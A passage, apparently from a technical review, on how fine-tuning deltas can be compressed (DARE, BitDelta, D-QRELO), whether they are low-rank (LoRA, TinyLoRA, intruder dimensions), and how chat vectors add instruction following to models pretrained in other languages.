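Yu and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that DARE works well when the delta's entries are small, for example within about 0.002 of zero, and may fail otherwise. The variance formula gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold. The fraction that can be deleted should fall gradually as the delta grows, at a rate that depends on how well its contributions agree in sign.

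Deng and colleagues found a similar failure in a 7B maths model trained partly on a large corpus of mathematical text. Its weights had changed by an average of 0.017. Deleting 10% of the changes with DARE reduced its GSM8K score from 64.5 to 51, and deleting 30% reduced it to 0. Keeping the largest changes worked better, and the model scored 61 at 30% deletion and 47.5 at 50%. When the changes are this large, DARE's random error does more damage than the systematic shrinkage caused by deleting the smallest ones.

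They also found that 1/(1−p) is often too large a multiplier. A smaller one shrinks the intended effect but also reduces the noise. Let r be the variance of DARE's error divided by s². If the multiplier is chosen to keep an average share a of the effect, the expected squared error, relative to s², is

(1 − a)² + a²·r

which is smallest at a = 1/(1+r). In the example with 4,096 contributions of the same sign, r is about 0.002 and the standard multiplier is almost ideal. With random signs r is 9, so a is a tenth, and the best multiplier at 90% deletion is 1, which means no rescaling at all.

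In practice the best values lie in between. For BERT, a small language model from 2018, Deng and colleagues found that the best multipliers at 99% deletion were roughly 56 and 30 on two tasks, where DARE would use 100. Tuning the multiplier also helped WizardMath 7B. At 99% deletion, its GSM8K score rose from 0 with the standard multiplier to 35.6 with a tuned one, still about a third below the 54.9 it scored with the full delta.

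The training method also affects how much of the delta can be deleted. When Deng and colleagues used ordinary DARE to delete 99% of BERT's delta, its accuracy on a sentiment task was 88.2% if they had penalized the size of the delta during training and 51.0% if they had not.

### Keeping only the signs

Deletion shrinks the file by less than the fraction of entries deleted. Deleting 99% of BERT's delta reduced the file from 417.7 to 11.4 megabytes, a factor of 37 instead of 100, presumably because the file also has to record where the remaining entries are. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) avoids recording positions by keeping every entry but storing only its sign. It also stores one scale, α, for each matrix, so every entry becomes +α or −α.

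The best scale is easy to find. The squared error is the sum of (|δᵢ| − α)² over all n entries. Its derivative with respect to α is −2 · Σ(|δᵢ| − α), which is zero when

α = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|) / n

So α should be the average absolute entry. Putting this value back into the squared error shows how much of the delta is lost:

share of squared size lost = 1 − α² / (average of δᵢ²)

For normally distributed entries with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ·√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The share lost is therefore 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, which is far less than DARE's error at 90% deletion. This α also preserves the sum of the entries' absolute values, so it avoids the shrinkage that makes keeping only the largest entries work badly.

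Liu and colleagues then adjust the scales so that the compressed model's outputs match the original's on 800 short pieces of web text. The signs stay fixed, so this step trains only one number per matrix. They tested the result on MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations out of ten. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 6.56 originally, 6.31 with signs and average scales, and 6.47 after the adjustment. The 13B version went from 6.98 to 6.95 and the 70B version from 7.12 to 7.06. The researchers put the usual loss at 0.1 to 0.2 points, but Mistral 7B Instruct fell further, from 6.86 to 6.43.

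The adjustment mattered more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Llama 2 70B Chat originally scored 52.8. With only signs and average scales, it scored 41.6, below its base model's 44.8. The adjustment raised the score to 51.4.

Some other benchmarks are poor tests of whether the delta survived. The base version of Mistral 7B scores 37.8 on GSM8K and its instruction-tuned version scores 32.8, so a method that destroyed the delta would appear to improve the model. Liu and colleagues therefore emphasize tests on which base models score poorly.

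For Llama 2 7B, the compressed delta takes 1.24 gigabytes, compared with 13.48 for the full model. A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of a base model can keep one copy of the base in memory and add a compressed delta for each version.

The method works better on dense deltas than on sparse ones because it cannot represent zero. It assigns −α to every entry that is exactly zero, which changes weights that training did not. The share of the delta's squared norm that is lost rises from 36% when all entries follow a normal distribution to 87% when 80% of them are zero and the rest are normal. This could be a problem for the delta of an RL stage alone, but the SFT stage usually makes the full delta from base to chat model dense.

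Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, tested how the scale affects Llama 3 8B Instruct's performance. Small errors in the average size reduced performance quickly. But when they kept the signs and replaced the sizes of the individual entries with random numbers that had the right average, the model did about as well as with BitDelta. The exact size of each change seems to matter little as long as the average is right. They also sorted the entries into groups by size and gave each group its own average. With 16 groups, which takes four bits per entry, the model already outperformed the original.

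### Larger deltas in newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined newer models and found average weight changes of 0.002 to 0.004, compared with mostly less than 0.0008 in the models used to develop these compression methods. They link the increase to the amount of SFT data. When they increased the number of maths examples used to train Llama 3.1 8B from 100,000 to 14 million, the average change grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021 and the existing methods worked less and less well.

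Li and colleagues then compared methods on released models. BitDelta used a sixteenth of the delta's original storage and the other methods an eighth.

| Model and test | Base | Tuned | Random deletion | Largest entries | BitDelta | D-QRELO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, GSM8K | 5.5 | 88.9 | 9.7 | 45.6 | 39.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, instruction following | 34.6 | 82.2 | 48.3 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
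| Qwen3 30B Instruct, instruction following | 39.4 | 83.2 | 50.7 | 74.2 | 71.9 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen3 8B, competition maths | 7.8 | 45.6 | 3.2 | 18.7 | 8.1 | 42.3 |

Random deletion removes most of the improvement from tuning. Keeping the largest entries works better, as it did for the large delta that Deng and colleagues studied. The Qwen models' instruction-following scores fall less steeply than their maths scores. D-QRELO, the researchers' own method, first stores the signs and a scale, as BitDelta does, and then adds a low-rank correction for the remainder. It lost about 6% of performance on average across the five models in their main comparison. The deltas of newer models can therefore still be compressed, but simple deletion no longer works well on them.

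Size may be only part of the reason. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how strongly a delta changes a model's probabilities for the next token and compared this with the same delta after randomizing its signs. Call the ratio ρ. It measures how well the changes work together across the whole model. In the example with 4,096 contributions to one output, the corresponding ratio is s² divided by the sum of the squared contributions, which is 4,096 when all the signs agree and about 1 when they are random. In terms of the share p that DARE deletes, Shiromani's formula for the damage relative to the effect of the full delta is

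relative damage = p / ((1 − p) · ρ)

This applies the same variance formula to the whole model. Where DARE works, the formula predicted the damage measured on released deltas to within about a factor of two. The table applies the formula to Shiromani's average values of ρ, most of which come from Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Training stage | ρ | Predicted damage at 90% deletion | Predicted damage at 99% deletion |
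|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (a late stretch) | 0.87 | 1,030% | 11,400% |
| SFT | 3.2 | 280% | 3,100% |
| RL directly from the base model | 616 | 1.5% | 16% |
| DPO | 1,702 | 0.5% | 6% |
| RL with verifiable rewards after DPO | 408 | 2.2% | 24% |

The values above 100% mean only that deletion should fail, because the formula assumes small changes. The pretraining row fits the WizardCoder result, since continual pretraining is the same kind of training as pretraining. Olmo 3's SFT stage moved its weights by about 15% of their size, which is a lot and may explain why the SFT row looks inconsistent with DARE's success on the Wizard models. In Shiromani's own SFT runs on a small Qwen model, the delta's effect, relative to that of a random change of equal size, fell roughly in proportion to the distance the weights moved. Longer SFT would then make deletion harder, both by enlarging the delta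 and by making its entries work together less.

DPO and RL deltas should be much easier to sparsify if they are first separated from the SFT delta. Randomly deleting entries from the combined delta would add noise from the SFT part, which could obscure the much smaller change made by DPO or RL.

### A change spread across the weights

When random deletion works, the new behaviour can't depend on a few irreplaceable changes. If it needed ten particular entries, all ten would survive 90% deletion only once in ten billion attempts. Different random selections of entries to keep also work about equally well. In one of Deng and colleagues' experiments, BERT with 99% of its delta deleted and a tuned multiplier for each layer averaged 89.6% on the sentiment task over four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with 90.3% for the full delta. Any two such selections share only about 1% of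 their entries.

Tang and colleagues found that the deletion doesn't have to be random. They multiplied all the negative entries in Llama 3 8B Instruct's delta by one factor and all the positive ones by another, chosen to compensate. The GSM8K score stayed between 74 and 76 for factors from 0.5 to 1.5. They then grouped the entries by the sign of each change multiplied by its gradient. Reducing the negative group by only 10%, and enlarging the positive group to compensate, cut the score to 26.8. Most other factors they tried cut it to 0. The model still works with large errors that mostly cancel, but fails with much smaller ones that all push its loss in the same direction.

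They also reversed the signs of some randomly chosen entries and enlarged the others to compensate. The model still performed well as long as they reversed only a modest share. They say this challenges the idea that signs are critical. It shows that no individual sign is critical, but the overall pattern still matters a great deal. In Shiromani's measurements, randomizing all the signs in a DPO delta typically removes more than 99.9% of its effect on the model's probabilities.

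The delta is thus redundant in that many different small parts of it, once rescaled, can replace the whole. Tang and colleagues conclude that trying to infer what tuning did from one or a few local parameters is likely futile. That is reasonable for individual weights, but random deletion can't show that the change isn't concentrated in particular layers. DARE at 90% keeps about a tenth of the entries in every matrix, so a behaviour that depended on only a few layers could survive it just as well as one that depended on all of them.

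## Is the change low-rank?

Calling the change made by chat tuning low-rank can mean either that a low-rank change is enough to turn a base model into a chat model, or that full fine-tuning, where every weight is free to move, makes a low-rank change. LoRA's success supports the claim that a low-rank change is enough, provided that the adapted layers include those that hold most of the weights and the rank is high enough to fit the training data. Because LoRA limits the rank, its success isn't evidence of what full fine-tuning does. Most of the weight changes from full fine-tuning that researchers have examined are far from low-rank.

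### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

The idea grew out of work on a different quantity. In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues asked how many numbers one has to train to solve a task. Instead of training all the weights, they trained a short list z of d numbers and turned it into weight changes with a fixed random matrix P:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of dimensions, d, in which training can reach a chosen share of full training's performance, usually 90%. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) measured it for pretrained language models and found that it was small. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), this finding led Hu and colleagues (2021) to suppose that good low-rank changes exist and that LoRA works because it can find them.

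A low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply a low rank. If d is 1, the change to each matrix is a single trained number times a fixed random matrix, which almost certainly has full rank. The idea that the change is low-rank was therefore a further hypothesis, which had to be tested by training models.

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r) · BA

where B is the tall thin matrix, A is the short wide one and α is a fixed scale. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The original W stays frozen. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 16 means training 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.78% of the full count. Rank 1 means training 8,192, or about 0.05%.

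Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on tasks such as classifying sentences, writing database queries and summarizing conversations. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues object that these tasks are easy for modern models, and compare the two methods on code and maths instead.

### When LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning

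Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on question-and-answer datasets, and separately on much larger collections of raw text. These are the peak scores they report for LoRA at rank 256, the highest they used in this comparison, and for full fine-tuning:

| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
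| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |

LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning on the question-and-answer data but worse in continual pretraining. When trained on raw code, it needed all 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning on 4 billion.

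Lower ranks did worse on code. After four passes through the programming questions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. For maths, rank 64 was nearly enough, at 62.4%, even though the maths dataset is larger. Biderman and colleagues suggest that maths problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data.

Biderman and colleagues also trained models on the Tülu 2 mixture of conversations and other tasks. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on MT-Bench, GSM8K and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even at lower ranks. Ivison and colleagues (2023) had found a gap between the two methods on the same mixture with Llama 2 models of three sizes, using a version of LoRA that also compresses the frozen base weights. Biderman and colleagues found LoRA sensitive to its settings, so the results may differ partly because of how well each group tuned those settings.

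In 2025, John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines published a broader comparison, *LoRA Without Regret*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tulu 3's instruction data and on part of a reasoning dataset, with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. At high ranks, the loss fell along nearly the same curve as in full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it followed that curve for a while and then fell more slowly. This slowdown came later at higher ranks.

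Thinking Machines attributes this to limited capacity. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per trained parameter. A typical loss is around 1 bit per token, so a dataset's token count gives a rough upper bound on the bits needed to memorize it. A rank-256 LoRA on every matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 640 million parameters, enough to store about 1.3 billion bits. The two question-and-answer datasets need far less than this, while 20 billion tokens of raw text could require far more, which fits the results in the table.

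However, the estimate is too crude to use for choosing a rank. By this estimate, rank 16 can store about 80 million bits, which should be just enough for the 73 million tokens of programming questions, yet it scored 14 points below the best full fine-tuning score. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, found that ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples of clinical note-taking, while ranks of 8 and above kept up.

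LoRA's performance also depends on which layers it adapts. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs to cover the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, rank 256 on the attention matrices did worse than rank 128 on the MLP matrices, although each trains about 250 million parameters. LoRA also needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and in some settings large batches hurt it more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank.

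RL needs much less capacity. When Thinking Machines used RL to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, a rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. They had expected this because their RL methods train the model on one reward per response. A reward that only records whether the answer is right carries at most one bit. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, while the LoRA has 3 million parameters.

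### Thirteen trained numbers

By this reasoning even rank 1 is generous. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the lower limit with a method they call TinyLoRA. It takes the r strongest pieces of the original matrix, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ the strengths, and keeps them fixed. Training can only change how these pieces mix:

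ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix, and the v's are the only trained numbers. The researchers mostly used r = 2. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, so one can tune a whole model by training a single number.

Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with GRPO brought Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, and training 120 brought it to 95%. SFT with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues propose that in SFT the model has to absorb every detail of the example answers, including those that don't matter for solving the problem, whereas the reward in RL separates what helps from what doesn't.

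How much the 13 numbers added is less clear. The paper gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76% in the text, but as 88.2% in its main results table, where 76.0% belongs to the 3B model. The gain could therefore be 15 points or about 3. A set of six maths tests, most of them harder, is more informative:

| Trained numbers, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Average on six maths tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 |
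| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gives about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gives 87%. The scores before training and after full fine-tuning come from another group's paper, so small differences in testing could affect these fractions.

The result may also depend on Qwen. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers for the same performance, and with fewer than five they barely improved. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. One of their theories is that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. All their models were already instruction-tuned, and all their tests were in maths, so the experiment doesn't show that training 13 numbers could turn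 a base model into a chat model.

Each of the 13 trained numbers shifts nearly every weight in many matrices at once, so the delta is dense, though its rank is at most 2 in each matrix. Full RL, by contrast, tends to leave most stored weights unchanged. Such compact updates are also useful in proofs about generalization. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to bound how well an RL-trained model will do on new problems, since an update that takes few bits to describe can memorize little of the training set.

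Zhu and colleagues found that full RL mostly makes little change to the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices, while SFT changes them more. In RL, they saw no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA from PiSSA, a variant that starts from those strongest directions. Forcing updates into these directions often made training unstable. Yet TinyLoRA works even though it updates only these directions. A restricted change can evidently work even if unrestricted training would make a quite different one, so we have to measure the deltas from full fine-tuning directly.

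### Measuring the rank of an ordinary delta

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of the weight changes from RL in four models, using DPO, PRIME, KTO and GRPO. On average, the matrices of changes had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. These figures cover only the RL stage, not the whole change from base to chat model.

These are exact ranks, and rounding alone can push them to the maximum. Suppose training adds 0.0005 to every weight of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. This change has rank 1, and its one singular value is about 2. Storing the result in bfloat16 then rounds every weight. For weights near 0.01, the rounding errors are typically about 0.000018, and if they follow no pattern, they form a random matrix whose largest singular value is about

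2 × √4,096 × 0.000018 ≈ 0.0023

The errors are roughly 900 times weaker than the real change, but they spread over every direction, so the exact rank becomes 4,096 even though the effective rank is still 1.

Effective rank can also mislead when the changes are as small as they often are in RL, because rounding then erases many entries completely instead of altering them slightly. In the earlier four-by-four example, erasing everything except the diagonal of the matrix with equal entries would raise its effective rank from 1 to 4. A change that is low-rank in the training program's 32-bit copy could therefore look high-rank in the released model. Mukherjee and colleagues' figures rule out an exactly low-rank change in the stored weights, but a few directions may still have accounted for most of the change before rounding.

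Rounding matters less in continual pretraining, where the changes are larger. Biderman and colleagues examined the deltas from full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on raw code. In one attention matrix, the largest 2,000 or so of the delta's 4,096 singular values accounted for 90% of its squared size. After 250 million tokens, the deltas already had effective ranks 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA ranks, and their effective ranks rose with further training. These were higher in the MLP layers than in attention, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle.

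In standard random matrix theory, a large square matrix of pure noise (independent random numbers) has an effective rank of about 51% of the maximum, or roughly 2,090 out of 4,096. By this measure, the delta from code training is hard to distinguish from noise. The original weight matrix has a similar spectrum, and Biderman and colleagues got similar results by adding small random numbers to a weight matrix.

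A high effective rank doesn't mean that the delta is noise, or that the model needs all those directions. Suppose a single direction carries 5% of a delta's squared size and random noise makes up the rest. That direction would be about seven times as strong as any direction in the noise and might produce all of the new behaviour, but the effective rank would still be above 2,000. Biderman and colleagues note that reconstructing a matrix may take a higher rank than performing the task. They also caution that instruction tuning may produce lower-rank deltas than the continual pretraining they analysed.

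### Truncating a chat model's delta

The more direct test is to delete the weak directions and see whether the chat model still works. Liu and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B Chat as a comparison for BitDelta, their method of storing only signs and a scale. They computed the singular value decomposition of each matrix's delta and kept the strongest 16 or 128 pieces. The compressed versions in this table include a further adjustment after the initial compression:

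| Version | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | not tested | 13.6 | 39.0 |
| Chat model, full delta | 6.56 | 22.7 | 45.3 |
| Signs and scales | 6.47 | 20.2 | 45.0 |
| Strongest 128 directions | 5.85 | 11.8 | 43.3 |
| Strongest 16 directions | 4.99 | 5.1 | 42.4 |

In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, storing 128 directions at 16 bits per number takes as much space as storing one sign per entry:

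2 × 4,096 × 128 × 16 = 16,777,216 bits = 4,096 × 4,096 × 1 bit

For the same storage, the signs preserve the model's conversational ability much better than the truncated versions do. They also do better on maths, where the truncated versions score below the base model. The adjustment partly caused those low maths scores, since rank 128 scored 17.8 on GSM8K without it, but that is still well below the full chat model's score.

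On TruthfulQA, by contrast, sixteen directions keep more than half of the improvement over the base model, and 128 keep about two thirds. Some of what tuning changed seems to lie in the strongest directions, but holding a good conversation also depends on many weaker ones. Liu and colleagues also plotted the spectrum of one matrix from Vicuna 7B, a chat model fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 base, and described the delta as fairly high-rank.

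The poor results from truncation are compatible with LoRA's success on the Tülu mixture. LoRA limits the rank from the start, so training can adjust the available directions to work well together, whereas truncation removes directions that the full solution relied on. The comparison isn't exact, because Llama 2 Chat went through Meta's own SFT and preference tuning. A cleaner test would train a base model on the same chat data twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, then truncate the fully fine-tuned delta to LoRA's rank.

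### Same scores, different changes

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning runs that reached similar test scores. They used RoBERTa on six classification tasks, Llama 2 7B on code and maths, and an older Llama 7B on instruction following. For each weight matrix, they took the ten strongest output directions after tuning and looked for similar ones in the original matrix.

After full fine-tuning, nearly all of the strongest directions had a close counterpart in the original. After LoRA, some did not. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new ones intruder dimensions. Formally, a direction y is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original direction xᵢ is below a chosen threshold ε:

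maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, the maths model had none and looked much like the fully fine-tuned model.

Low rank itself probably explains part of this. A delta of size 1 spread evenly over 16 directions has a strength of 0.25 in each, while a delta of the same size spread like random noise over a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a strength of only about 0.03 in its strongest direction. A low-rank delta is therefore more likely to contain a direction strong enough to stand out among those of the original matrix.

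The difference affects behaviour that the target test doesn't measure. The researchers measured forgetting by RoBERTa's loss on its pretraining data and Llama 2's performance on unrelated tasks. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both did equally well on the target task. But LoRA runs with high learning rates had many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Changing LoRA's scale α also led to more intruders and more forgetting, while scores on the target task stayed similar. In the learning-rate experiments with RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with test accuracy.

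Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause the forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths with rank-256 LoRA, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the target task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. The deltas' effective ranks did not explain the differences in the models' behaviour.

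LoRA's disadvantage grows when developers tune a model repeatedly. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA change into the weights before the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. Thinking Machines later found that LoRA matched the losses and rewards of full fine-tuning under the right conditions, but did not compare the weight changes, so LoRA may have reached the same scores by changing the weights differently.

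## Does a chat vector restore instruction following?

In published tests, adding a chat vector to a further pretrained base model usually restores instruction following, and it often works better than the fine-tuning a small team could afford. But the new model also picks up behaviors from the donor, the chat model that supplies the vector. The most troublesome is answering or reasoning in the donor's default language.

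### One subtraction and one addition

Huang and colleagues added the chat vector of Llama 2 13B to their Traditional Chinese version of the same base model:

θ(Chinese chat model) = θ(Chinese Llama 2) + θ(Llama 2 Chat) − θ(Llama 2)

Suppose a weight is 0.0100 in Llama 2, 0.0103 in Llama 2 Chat and 0.0120 in the Chinese model. The chat vector's entry for that weight is 0.0003, and adding it to the Chinese model's weight gives 0.0123. Repeating this for all 13 billion weights requires no training and no instruction data. The Chinese model is Llama 2 plus a delta, so adding that delta to Llama 2 Chat would give the same result, apart from rounding.

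The subtraction and the addition both need matrices of the same shape. This causes trouble when developers add tokens to a model's vocabulary, which they often do so that it can process a new language more efficiently. The embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each token, has one row per token. So does the output layer, which turns the final list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. Adding tokens adds rows to both layers, and the chat vector has no values for those rows.

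Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze 7B, a version of Mistral 7B further pretrained in Traditional Chinese. They left Breeze's embedding and output layers unchanged and added the vector from Mistral 7B Instruct, at half strength, to all the other weights. The merged model scored 7.77 out of 10 on their main test, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version, so the vector can apparently work without these two layers.

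### How the Chinese models scored

The main test was the Vicuna benchmark, 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, which GPT-4 translated into Chinese. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, correctness, detail and use of language, counting its own answers as 10.

The alternative to the vector was fine-tuning on about 80,000 prompts and responses in Traditional Chinese, along with some translation and summarization data. Huang and colleagues also tested both together, adding the vector after fine-tuning. A fourth model started from Llama 2 Chat and went through the same Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning. They repeated the first three set-ups with Chinese-LLaMA 13B, another group's further pretrained model, and Chinese-Alpaca 13B, its fine-tuned version. These are the scores without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the conversation):

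| Model | Their own Chinese Llama 2 | Chinese-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, then vector | 7.03 | 7.07 |
| Chinese pretraining, then fine-tuning | 6.13 | 7.58 |
| Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning, then vector | 7.37 | 7.86 |
| Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.46 | not tested |

In the first column, the vector alone scores higher than fine-tuning on 80,000 examples. GPT-4 both wrote those examples and marked the answers, which if anything should have favoured the fine-tuned model. In the second column, fine-tuning scores higher, so the comparison depends on the quality of the fine-tuning.

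The last two rows of the first column show models that both got Meta's chat tuning, the Chinese pretraining and the Chinese fine-tuning, but in a different order. The model that got the chat tuning last, as a vector, scored 0.91 points higher. Huang and colleagues suggest that further training erodes the abilities that Llama 2 Chat started with.

With only 80 questions, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.3 if individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. On that assumption, the vector's lead of 0.90 over fine-tuning is probably real, but the extra 0.34 from using both could be due to chance. A system prompt lowered the scores of all four models in the first column. The vector-only model lost the most, falling from 7.03 to 6.04, but it still scored higher than the fine-tuned model, which fell to 5.50.

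The method also worked with other donor models and another language. Vectors from Xwin and Tulu 2 DPO, two chat models that other groups built on Llama 2, gave the Chinese model scores of 7.28 and 6.85. A Korean version of Llama 2 7B scored 6.08 with the Llama 2 vector added, compared with 4.15 for a fine-tuned version of the Korean model.

Huang and colleagues also checked what the models had forgotten, using 7B versions trained later on different data. On the original English questions, the fine-tuned model scored 1.64 and the model with the vector scored 7.04, not far below the 7.91 of Llama 2 7B Chat. On the Chinese questions, the two scored 6.33 and 6.58. The paper also reports that the vector preserves knowledge, based on a four-option Traditional Chinese exam. The further pretrained model scored 25.9% on that exam, compared with 27.3% after fine-tuning and 26.9% with the vector. Guessing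 would give 25%, so the exam can't show that the models kept their knowledge, or that they had it to begin with.

The only evidence on longer conversations is one example, in which the user asks the model to remember the words "lightning bolt". The model with fine-tuning and the chat vector recalls them later, while the model that started from Llama 2 Chat and then went through Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning does not. This is consistent with the scores. The fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges, so any skill at following a conversation had to come from elsewhere.

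### Answers in the wrong language

The biggest defect is that a model with the vector may understand a Chinese question and then answer it in English. Huang and colleagues ran a language detector on the answers to the 80 questions and to a larger set of Chinese safety prompts. For Chinese-LLaMA they also tried the vector at half strength:

| Chinese-LLaMA 13B with | GPT-4 score | In Chinese, 80 questions | In Chinese, safety prompts |
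|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 7.07 | 65.0% | 20.9% |
| Half vector | 4.61 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning and full vector | 7.86 | 66.3% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning and half vector | 7.89 | 100% | 100% |

With the full vector, Chinese-LLaMA answered 52 of the 80 questions in Chinese. Full marks on all 52 would contribute only 6.5 to its average of 7.07, so GPT-4 must have given credit for answers in the wrong language too. Someone wanting a Chinese chatbot would probably rate this model well below 7.07. The researchers' own Chinese model had a milder version of the problem, answering 92.5% of the questions and 62.6% of the safety prompts in Chinese. The Korean model answered all 80 questions in Korean.

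Halving the vector fixed the language, but the model without fine-tuning lost much of its ability to follow instructions. When Chinese-LLaMA had already been fine-tuned, half the vector fixed the language without lowering the score. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning had already taught the model to follow instructions, so it didn't need the other half. Huang and colleagues tried only full and half strength in this comparison. A value in between might give a better compromise for the model without fine-tuning, but they leave that search to future research.

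They also acknowledge two larger gaps. They had no human evaluation, so the results depend on GPT-4's judgement. Nobody outside Meta has the preference data behind Llama 2 Chat, so they couldn't compare the vector with the same preference tuning done in Chinese. All the alternatives they tested used only supervised fine-tuning in Chinese, and they leave open whether a chat vector can fully replace preference tuning.

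### What Basque speakers thought

Two years later, Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) provided the missing human evaluation for Basque in *DIPLomA*. They started from Llama-eus, a version of Llama 3.1 8B further pretrained on a 531-million-word Basque corpus, and added the difference in weights between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its base model. This vector covered every layer, including the embedding and output layers.

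For comparison, they machine-translated a large instruction dataset into Basque and filtered it to 261,000 examples. They mixed these with English examples at a ratio of four to one, and fine-tuned both Llama 3.1 Instruct and Llama-eus on the mixture. Native speakers judged whether each model correctly followed each of 100 Basque instructions. A professional translator and lexicographer separately judged whether the answers were grammatical, fluent and idiomatic. GPT-4o graded the answers to the English versions of the instructions.

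| Model | Basque instructions | Quality of Basque | English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 15% | 37% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, fine-tuned | 45% | 58% | 77% |
| Llama-eus, fine-tuned | 42% | 76% | 63% |
| Llama-eus plus delta | 69% | 79% | 76% |

The delta scored 24 points higher than the better fine-tuned model, a gap unlikely to be due to the choice of the 100 instructions. Good Basque made up 79% of its answers, so at most about a fifth could have been in the wrong language. On English instructions, it scored five points lower than Llama 3.1 Instruct. The fine-tuned models learned from machine-translated examples and had no preference tuning in Basque, so they represent what is practical for a small language, not a full tuning process.

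GPT-4o also graded the Basque answers. Its scores were three to eight points higher than the human judges' scores, but it ranked the four models in the same order and matched human judgments on 86% to 94% of individual answers. This makes Huang and colleagues' reliance on GPT-4 somewhat less worrying, though their judge was an older model that scored answers in a different language on a ten-point scale.

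### Updating a model with recent news

Developers can also use the method to add new knowledge in a language that the model already handles well. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, call the delta an "instruction residual". They collected about 2 million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, and trained both the chat and base versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion tokens from these articles. They then added the residual to the trained base model.

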